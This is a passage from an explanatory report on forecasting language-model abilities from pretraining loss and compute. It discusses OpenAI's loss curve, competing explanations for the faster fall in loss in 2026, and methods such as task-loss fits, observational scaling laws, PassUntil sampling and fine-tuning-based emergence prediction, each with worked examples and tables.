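| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning, the starting point for later reasoning models |
| Current models | below 0.80 | more than 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
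| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further abilities that transform the field |

These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94, but they can't be compared directly with it because code is more repetitive than ordinary text and the tokenizers differ.

KIberblick reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single thread of the company's internal chat. Pachocki expects something comparable at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know which abilities will appear and says perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

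The chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but wished for a version with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without the FLOP figures, nobody outside OpenAI can fit a formula like Chinchilla's to the points, because a lower loss could come from a larger run, a better algorithm or better text. The chart therefore shows that pretraining is still improving, but not how much a given increase in scale contributes.

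Another gap, which Pachocki acknowledges according to KIberblick, is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. This floor greatly affects estimates of how far away the forecast range is. If the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.30, it removes only 15%. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor at Chinchilla's size. At that rate, the developer would need about 25 times as much effective compute with the higher floor, but only 2.5 times with the lower one. These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI's models surely have a different rate.

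### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

In OpenAI's data, the loss starts to fall much faster in early 2026. Cotra and Denain, who analysed the data for METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

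One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research that improves pretraining. Some evidence suggests that it could. According to an Anthropic essay cited by Air Street Press, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company's staff merge, and models pick the better next research step about 64% of the time, up from 51% the previous November. Moskovitz described a jump in November 2025 in how far staff could trust the models, and a bigger one in February 2026.

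The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though. A model released in early 2026 must have started training months earlier, and most of the research behind it would be older still. Moskovitz also judged that Anthropic's Mythos model had worse research taste than an average researcher, though perhaps an average researcher at Anthropic. And Pachocki himself seems to expect the main effect later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

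The more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI had far more hardware than its earlier pretraining runs used, so it could follow with several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for a large run of three or four months. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

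OpenAI's figures offer some support. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.876 for GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing about the same loss for the much later GPT-5.5. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main line of models to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a larger model.

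The bend may also be partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this, and separately raises the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same code into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If GPT-4's tokenizer cut a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one cut it into 900, a model that predicted the whole file equally well would see its loss per token rise from 0.91 to 1.01. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, real progress after GPT-4 could look like a flat line. However, the tokenizer change would not make the loss fall faster in 2026 if the models on both sides of the bend used the same tokenizer.

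The small size of the test set probably matters less than it seems, because every model was tested on the same code, and an unusually hard file will be hard for all of them. It would be a worse problem if the newer models had trained on code resembling the test set, because their loss on it would then fall faster than their loss on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact but does not rule it out.

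On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude to the company's latest internal models. Anthropic measures loss on its own data, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but finds the change less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If AI-assisted research were the main cause of the faster fall, one would expect a clear bend in Anthropic's curve too, since its staff rely heavily on Claude. The weaker bend suggests that much of the change was specific to OpenAI.

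Catching up is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the bend, though AI may also have helped with the later models. The forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. The loss has to fall by 0.06 to 0.08 to get from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68, which would take about five or six months at the rate since February 2026, or roughly three years at the earlier rate. If OpenAI was catching up, the flat years and the steep months belong to one interrupted trend, and the average over the whole period is a better guide. The loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, or 0.058 a year, and at that rate it would reach the forecast range in 12 to 17 months.

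When the loss suddenly began to fall, METR found no matching bend in the models' measured abilities. It checked the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, and a similar index of its own. Techkoll describes a tentative explanation that three METR researchers published on 5 December. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance by reasoning at length before they answer, and that OpenAI's models improved in this way while their loss was barely changing. Overall ability could then rise steadily even if pretraining stalled for two years and then leapt ahead. A forecast based on loss alone that abilities would start to grow seven times as fast would have been wrong, at least by these two indices.

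### What a fair test of the forecast would need

Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. His objection applies to the milestones in the table, because Pachocki matched abilities to losses after seeing what the models could do. Every new model does something its predecessors could not, so one can always write a notable ability beside each point on a falling loss curve. One could match abilities to release dates or to OpenAI's spending in the same way.

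Loss may still be useful despite this objection. KIberblick reports Pachocki's view that falling loss has reliably signaled new abilities, and this may well be true as a general tendency. But someone deciding whether to prepare for automated hacking needs to know which ability is coming, and they could not have learned that from OpenAI's table.

The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is better in one respect, because Pachocki published it in advance. But as worded, it is nearly certain to come true. The milestones so far are 0.04 to 0.11 apart, so a further drop of 0.06 to 0.08 anywhere on the scale would probably bring something that an observer could call transformative. The forecast would be evidence for a special range only if it specified what will appear there that would not have appeared at 0.73.

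Here is an invented version that could fail:

> Developers will publish results on a fixed set of 100 AI research tasks that no model with a loss above 0.74 on OpenAI's code set has solved. Models with a loss of 0.70 or below will solve at least 30 of them. Models with a loss between 0.71 and 0.74 will solve no more than 10.

The developer would have to keep the test code and tokenizer the same, and report each model's loss before anyone runs the tasks. It would also need to give every model the same post-training, since GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses although o3 is far more capable. Waiting for new models with losses on either side of the range could take years. It would be quicker to save checkpoints from one large run as its loss passes 0.74, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.68, and post-train each one the same way. This would be expensive, and OpenAI would have to do it itself, but it would separate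 the effect of loss from the effect of when a model was developed.

The test would also need to compare the loss-based forecast with one made by extending a straight line through the models' earlier scores, plotted by date. If the line predicted the results equally well, using the loss would not have improved the forecast.

Pachocki suggests that nobody may be testing for the new abilities. That would make all of this harder, because people can't write tasks for abilities they haven't thought of. Outside judges could help by examining a series of models without knowing their losses and listing the abilities that seemed new and important. If they didn't list more abilities for models with losses between 0.68 and 0.70 than for the others, there would be little reason to think that range is special.

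## Predicting test scores from loss and compute

A predicted loss is of little use for forecasting what a model will be able to do. The usual next step is to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to a test, then convert that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve. This method has predicted some benchmark scores to within a point and missed others by more than ten points. Researchers understand many of the misses, so a forecaster can often tell in advance when to distrust a prediction.

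### From loss to score in two steps

Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it unrelated to the test. Task loss covers only the correct answers to the test's questions. The tester gives the model each question followed by its correct answer and records the probability the model assigns to the answer's text. The task loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, divided by the answer's length and averaged over the questions.

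Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict the task loss L with a formula of the same form as Chinchilla's:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then convert the loss into a score. Their curve can be written as

score = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is roughly the score from guessing, m is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and m, and k sets how steep the curve is. A model with a high task loss scores about the same as guessing, and one with a very low task loss gets nearly everything right, so the score changes fastest in between.

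HellaSwag, for example, is a benchmark that asks which of four sentences best continues a short scene. The constants that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for it are E = 0.50, A = 11.23, B = 60.37, α = 0.20 and β = 0.26 for the first step, and g = 0.26, m = 0.99, k = 12.74 and L₀ = 0.77 for the second. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens has a predicted task loss of

L = 0.50 + 0.178 + 0.083 ≈ 0.76

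and a predicted score of

0.26 + 0.73 / (1 + e^(12.74 × (0.76 − 0.77))) ≈ 0.65

The table applies the same constants to four hypothetical models, each trained with 100 times the compute of the one before. The last column gives the range of scores if the predicted loss is off by 0.02 in either direction.

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted task loss | Predicted score | Score if the loss is off by 0.02 |
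|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 billion | 0.93 | 34% | 32–36% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.76 | 65% | 60–69% |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.66 | 85% | 82–88% |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 0.60 | 92% | 90–93% |

An error of 0.02 is less than 3% of the second model's loss, but it moves the score by almost five points because that model is on the steepest part of the curve. The same error moves the score much less near either end. Some tests have gentler curves. For MMLU, the 57-subject exam, k is only 4.83, and an error of 0.02 never moves the score by more than about two points.

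### Forecasts from small models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and used them to predict the task loss. To fit the S-shaped curve, it added models from the older Llama 2 family, which had used more compute. The final run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest small run, yet the forecast was only slightly below the final score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The paper shows this result for only one benchmark.

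Bhagia and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on four amounts of text. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two target models.

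| Benchmark | Questions | Error for the 7B model (points) | Error for the 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. The worst prediction was on ARC-Challenge, which Meta had predicted well. For the 7B model, the predicted task loss was 7.0% too high. Even with the true loss as input, the S-shaped curve was off by 7.6% of the score. Together, the two errors made the predicted score 16.9% too low. Meta's curve may have been more accurate because the Llama 2 models provided data at higher scores, whereas the ladder stopped at 1.3 billion parameters.

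Bhagia and colleagues suggest identifying unreliable forecasts in advance by measuring how much a benchmark's task loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest small model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7B model. The check is useful and takes little compute, but it would have missed the worst forecast, the one for ARC-Challenge, because that benchmark's task loss fluctuated less than average.

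Using more compute for the ladder also makes its predictions more accurate. Cutting the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the 7B model's to 0.1% raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder reduced the errors more than training the small ones for longer. The same ladder predicted a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa to within three points, though its errors were generally larger.

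These results depend on how the questions were asked. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, whereas most tests of large models list the options and ask for a letter. Small models can only guess in the letter format. The two OLMo 2 models learned the format suddenly, partway through training, at about the same time on every benchmark. To predict MMLU scores in this format, Bhagia and colleagues needed checkpoints from the target models, up to about halfway through training for the 7B model and a quarter of the way through for the 13B model. The forecasts were then accurate to within half a point, but the developer would already have paid for much of the run.

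### Predicting scores directly from compute

Since errors in the two steps can add up, some researchers prefer to skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit a formula with only two constants for each benchmark:

−log Q = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Suppose Q is 0.50 at 10^21 FLOP and 0.60 at 10^22. Then −log Q falls from 0.69 to 0.51, which is 74% of its earlier value. The next tenfold increase in compute reduces it by the same factor, to 0.38, so the forecast for Q at 10^23 FLOP is 0.69.

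Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the formula to the smaller ones. The formula predicted the larger models' scores on 12 benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, with an average error of 2.0 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on maths word problems. They also report that the formula extrapolated better than the two-step method on their data.

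Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite when they merged their two steps into one formula. But they had to fit that formula's seven constants to 16 finished models, which is much easier to get wrong than fitting two constants. The two teams' headline errors also aren't directly comparable, because Krajewski and colleagues' largest model had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run they fitted, while the two OLMo 2 models had about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed in this test and left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing. Their result is good evidence for short extrapolations on tasks that the small models can already partly do.

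### Using models that other people have trained

Few outsiders can afford to train a ladder of models, but they can use the scores of models that already exist. This is difficult because developers differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses this by giving each model a position on a few shared scales of ability.

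They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. They then looked for a few weighted combinations of the scores that would capture most of the differences between models. One combination, close to a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. The second put more weight on mathematics and coding, and the third mainly on programming. The method then uses two relationships:

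ability = a + b × log(compute), with a and b fitted separately for each family

log-odds of success on a task = c + d × ability, with c and d shared by all families

For example, suppose that a family's ability is 1 at 10^23 FLOP and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. If the log-odds of success on some task are −3 + 2 × ability, the family will score 27% at 10^23 FLOP and 73% at 10^24. A more efficient family will reach 73% with less compute, but at the same level of ability. Forecasters can therefore fit the relationship between ability and success to models from every developer, which gives them many more points along the curve than one family would. This example uses one scale of ability, whereas Ruan and colleagues used three.

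To test the method, they fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The tests included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, which were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and two kinds of arithmetic. For arithmetic, they fitted the method only to models with even less compute, because many of the 47 had already mastered it. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone, and the scores followed smooth S-shaped curves. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents from the scores of weaker models.

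Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and found four months later that the predictions remained accurate on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, but the estimates of the new models' ability came from their own benchmark scores, which exist only after training. To forecast a planned run, a forecaster would first have to predict its ability from compute, using the line fitted to its model family. That line may rest on only three or four models, and it will be wrong if the developer changes its training recipe.

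### What a compute budget allows after post-training

The methods so far mostly predict the scores of pretrained models, but the public uses post-trained models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how high a score developers can reach after post-training, given the amount of compute used for pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used scores for about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard of open models and tested another 2,400 models themselves. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that estimates the score 98% of models fall below at each level of pretraining compute.

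To see whether this boundary lasts, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, from before July 2024 to early 2025. They fitted the boundary on each period and tested it on the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Boundary on later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult tasks from BIG-bench | 70% | Steady |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, with harder questions than MMLU | 56% | Steady |
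| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Steady |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 42% | Steady |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 54% | Moved up |

"Steady" here means that the share of later models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a fairly weak test, because a boundary set at a score of 100% would also pass. Every model would be below it, and the share would be off by only two points. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that penalises boundaries that are too high, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. But taking compute into account helped only modestly. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share was off by 2.2 points with the S-shaped curve and by 3.6 with a flat line that ignored compute.

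The tests on later periods also used only amounts of compute that both periods covered, so they show whether better methods raised the attainable score with a given amount of compute, not whether the curve can predict the result of a larger run. The additional models, some released as late as March 2026, mostly scored below the old boundary, with the main exceptions in mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of their data. Some of both gains may come from longer pretraining, since the estimate holds model size fixed but not compute. Pretrained models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A forecast of a pretrained model's score is therefore a reasonable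 guide to the finished model's knowledge but a poor one to its mathematical ability.

### The probabilities of the wrong answers

Task loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a major reason why scores are hard to predict. For example, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if it gives each of the other three 0.2, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.5. The loss is the same in both cases.

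The researchers measured how closely results on individual questions followed compute in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, the probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, a smooth measure, did not restore it, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

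These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but have not shown that this works. For a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

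Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, a version of task loss that includes the wrong options. It converted into scores more accurately but had a much narrower range. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to random guessing and a loss of 0.65 to a score of 83%, so tiny errors in the predicted loss become large errors in the predicted score. On MMLU, the forecast for the 7B model was off by 9.0 points with this measure, compared with 0.6 points with ordinary task loss.

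### Tasks that do not follow a clean curve

Benchmarks that researchers choose for a forecasting study may be unusually predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

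The 39% figure doesn't measure how often the two-step method succeeds, because Lourie and colleagues used loss on general text instead of task loss. They also counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Some of the tasks that jumped might fit an S-shaped curve, but a forecaster with only small models would have trouble telling a task that is about to jump from one with no trend.

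Small details of an experiment can also change the result. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and more answer choices. The text used to measure loss matters too. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one training dataset looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

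Some apparent failures may come from badly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before a run, such as the size of each adjustment during training. They fitted scaling laws for pretraining loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale, they could not see a usable law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

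Small models need this much searching because few combinations of settings work well for them. About 8% of random combinations brought the 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28% for a 134-million-parameter model. At those rates, four random tries would miss every good combination 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger. Poor tuning therefore tends to make the smallest models look worse than they should, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic. Even with good tuning, small errors grow when a forecaster extends the curve. The researchers recommend using small experiments mainly to learn how a design behaves as it grows.

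Loss can also fall while a score stays about the same. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two model families, OPT and Pythia, on mathematics questions from MMLU. From the smallest OPT model to the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, loss fell by 31%, but accuracy stayed at 19–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

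The probabilities of the wrong options may explain much of this. Suppose a small model gives each of four numerical answers a probability of 0.02, because it puts most of its probability on text other than numbers. A larger model has learned that the answer should be one of the four and gives each 0.2. Its loss on the correct answer is 1.6, down from 3.9 for the small model, but it still picks the correct answer no more often than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows.

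Marín describes the flat scores as a ceiling, but they are weak evidence of one. The models were old when Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and are tiny by current standards, and each test had only 250 questions. Du and colleagues' models also did no better than guessing on MMLU until their loss fell far enough, and then improved. Marín notes that current models are much more complex and leaves open whether the result applies to them. The experiment is better evidence that a forecaster should not infer progress on a test from falling loss alone.

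### When to trust a predicted score

A forecaster can put reasonable trust in these methods if some of the fitted models already score clearly above chance, the developer keeps the same training recipe, and the extrapolation is short.

If no model scores above chance, forecasters cannot tell where the steep part of the curve begins. For example, the HellaSwag curve has its midpoint at a loss of 0.77. At a loss of 1.0, it gives a score of 30%, while a curve with its midpoint at 0.70 gives 28%, a difference that a 500-question test could easily miss. At a loss of 0.70, the scores are 78% and 62%. Forecasting performance on a task that every existing model fails therefore requires other methods.

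Both steps depend on the recipe, so if the developer changes the training text or the post-training, the forecaster should repeat the small runs or treat the old forecast as a rough guess.

It is less clear how far a forecaster can safely extrapolate. The average error was about 2 points when Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to 6.7 times the compute, and about 4 points when Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated to 80 and 200 times. These figures are only a rough guide because the benchmarks and methods differed. A forecaster can get a better estimate by leaving the largest existing models out of the fit, predicting their scores, and assuming that the error for a longer extrapolation will be at least as large.

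For a planned run of 10^27 FLOP, a smaller run within a factor of 100 would need at least 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times the compute of GPT-3. Large developers can afford that. Outsiders have to rely on published models, whose training recipes differ from that of the planned run, so their forecasts should give a wider range of scores.

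## Predicting abilities that smaller models do not yet show

When every available model scores zero, or no better than guessing, the forecaster needs another measure that still differs between models. Researchers have tried sampling far more answers, fine-tuning the models on the task, studying their rarest outputs, and scoring easier or partial versions of the task. All of these methods provide some information, but they have only been tested over increases in compute that are small compared with those developers plan.

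### Sampling until something succeeds

If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has only about a 1% chance of seeing a success, so the model will probably seem unable to do the task. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy called PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The tester keeps generating answers to a question until one or two pass, then divides the number of successes by the number of attempts to estimate the pass rate, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The researchers stopped after 10,000 or 100,000 attempts per question, depending on the task, if too few answers had passed.

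They then fit the pass rates of several small models with a formula that has no floor:

−log(pass rate) = c / N^α

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, whose negative natural logarithm is 9.21. If each tenfold rise in compute halves that number, successive rises reduce it to 4.61, 2.30 and 1.15, which correspond to pass rates of 1%, 10% and 32%. The starting pass rate is measured, but the forecast also depends heavily on the halving, which is an assumption.

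| What each tenfold rise in compute does to 9.21 | After 10× | After 100× | After 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 0.6 | 0.4% | 4% | 14% |
| Multiplies it by 0.5 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| Multiplies it by 0.4 | 2.5% | 23% | 55% |

The halving is hard to check on smaller models. By the same rule, a model with a tenth of the compute would succeed once in 100 million attempts, so 100,000 attempts would almost certainly produce no successes. A model with half the compute would succeed about once in 85,000. The forecaster therefore has to estimate the rate of improvement from models that are close in size, then extrapolate it over a much wider range of compute.

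To derive the formula, Hu and colleagues also assumed that the loss on every token of the answer falls at the same rate as models grow, that this loss can fall to zero, and that one way of writing the correct answer is much more likely than the others.

The method was tested on two series of models, one trained on code and the other on code mixed with other text. Each series had seven sizes, from about 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and the largest model's pass rate was predicted from the six smaller models.

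| Task and training text | Actual pass rate | Predicted with one curve for the whole test | Predicted with a curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing short programs (mixed) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Reasoning about dates (mixed) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji (mixed) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

A separate curve for each question usually helps because questions differ so much in difficulty. On one programming problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three had pass rates of 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81%. On an easier problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% to 80% over the same six models. An average of the two would mostly reflect the easier one.

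The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract is the best of these four results, and the film forecast was off by 19%. More importantly, the largest model had only about 2.5 times the compute of the next largest, and its pass rate never exceeded 6%, so these experiments don't show that the formula can predict a rise to a high score.

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not fit the formula. They tried eight puzzles in which the model has to follow an unusual pattern shown by examples in the prompt. On five of them, the pass rate grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The faster growth may occur because the network has several mechanisms for solving a task, and one that improves quickly takes over from one that improves slowly. A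 curve based on two mechanisms fitted better, but it had more constants to adjust. A task on which larger models first get worse, as in the U-shaped trends, would not fit the formula either.

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options gives a 25% pass rate, which hides tiny improvements. Lucky guesses can also distort results on other tasks. Hu and colleagues had to remove 9 of their 50 film questions because the titles were common words, such as "It", which small and large models produced about equally often by chance.

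### A longer test, and the cost of sampling

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar idea over a much wider range. They measured how often Pythia models solved 128 school maths word problems, then predicted the result for the largest, a 12-billion-parameter model trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Predictions of success in one attempt or within 100 became reliable once the fit included a model trained with at least a hundredth of that compute. Predicting success within 10,000 attempts required a model trained with about a thirtieth.

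The forecast error for one attempt levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm. If the true pass rate were 1%, that error would put the forecast between 0.6% and 1.6%, which is good enough for most purposes. But unlike Hu and colleagues' fit, this one included a floor on the negative logarithm, which was about 2 for single attempts. That would cap the pass rate at 14% for a model of any size. Later models solve nearly all problems of this kind, so extrapolating the fitted curve far beyond Pythia would have missed the most important part of the rise.

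Schaeffer and colleagues used Pythia, a model family from 2023, because newer families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, either lack enough saved checkpoints or don't disclose how much text each model was trained on. Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat the test on models from 2025 and 2026, though the developers of those models could.

Sampling can also take a lot of compute. Making 10,000 attempts at each of 400 tasks means 4 million in total. That is feasible when an answer is a few lines long, but if each attempt is a two-hour hacking exercise, the model must run for 8 million hours.

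Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, reduce the computation needed by making most of the attempts on the problems that a model finds hardest. They fit a curve to the spread of pass rates across the problems and use it to predict how many the model would solve with far more attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the hard problems matter most: gains from very large numbers of attempts come mainly from problems with tiny pass rates. A problem with a pass rate of 25% is already almost certain to be solved within 20 attempts.

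This method predicted results better than the usual straight-line fit on a logarithmic plot. It extrapolates over attempts by one model, so a forecaster would have to apply it to each small model and then extrapolate across model sizes. If a model has solved none of the problems, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Fine-tuning the models that fail

A small model that fails a task when given a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this shifts the point of emergence in a regular way. The more examples they used, the weaker the models that began to succeed. Their forecasting method follows the shift in the opposite direction, towards fewer examples:

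1. Take several checkpoints from one pretraining run, all of which fail the task, and record the pretraining loss L of each.
2. Fine-tune copies of every checkpoint on different amounts of task data, and test them.
3. Fit the scores with score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B. B is the score of a model without the ability, E is the loss at which scores start to rise, and A is how steeply they rise after that.
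4. Let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples D, through the "emergence law" E = k × (log D)^α + C. The constants k, α and C are fitted together with A and B.
5. Set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

Suppose models start to succeed at a loss of E = 1.60 + 0.05 × ln D, where D is the number of examples and the constants are invented. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples start to succeed at a loss of 2.03, and models fine-tuned on 500 examples at 1.91. With five examples in the prompt, the predicted threshold is 1.68. A scaling law can then estimate the compute needed to reach that loss.

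Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They removed the later checkpoints step by step to see how far ahead the method could predict.

| Test | What it measures | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 3.9× |
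| CoLA | Telling whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9× |

Unlike PassUntil, the method works on multiple-choice tests. But its standard of success was generous, since a forecast counted as correct if the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, models with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens, would differ in loss by only about 0.1, so a forecast could be wrong by roughly a factor of four in compute and still pass. Many forecasts came much closer, but on GSM8K one failed even though another, made with less compute, had succeeded.

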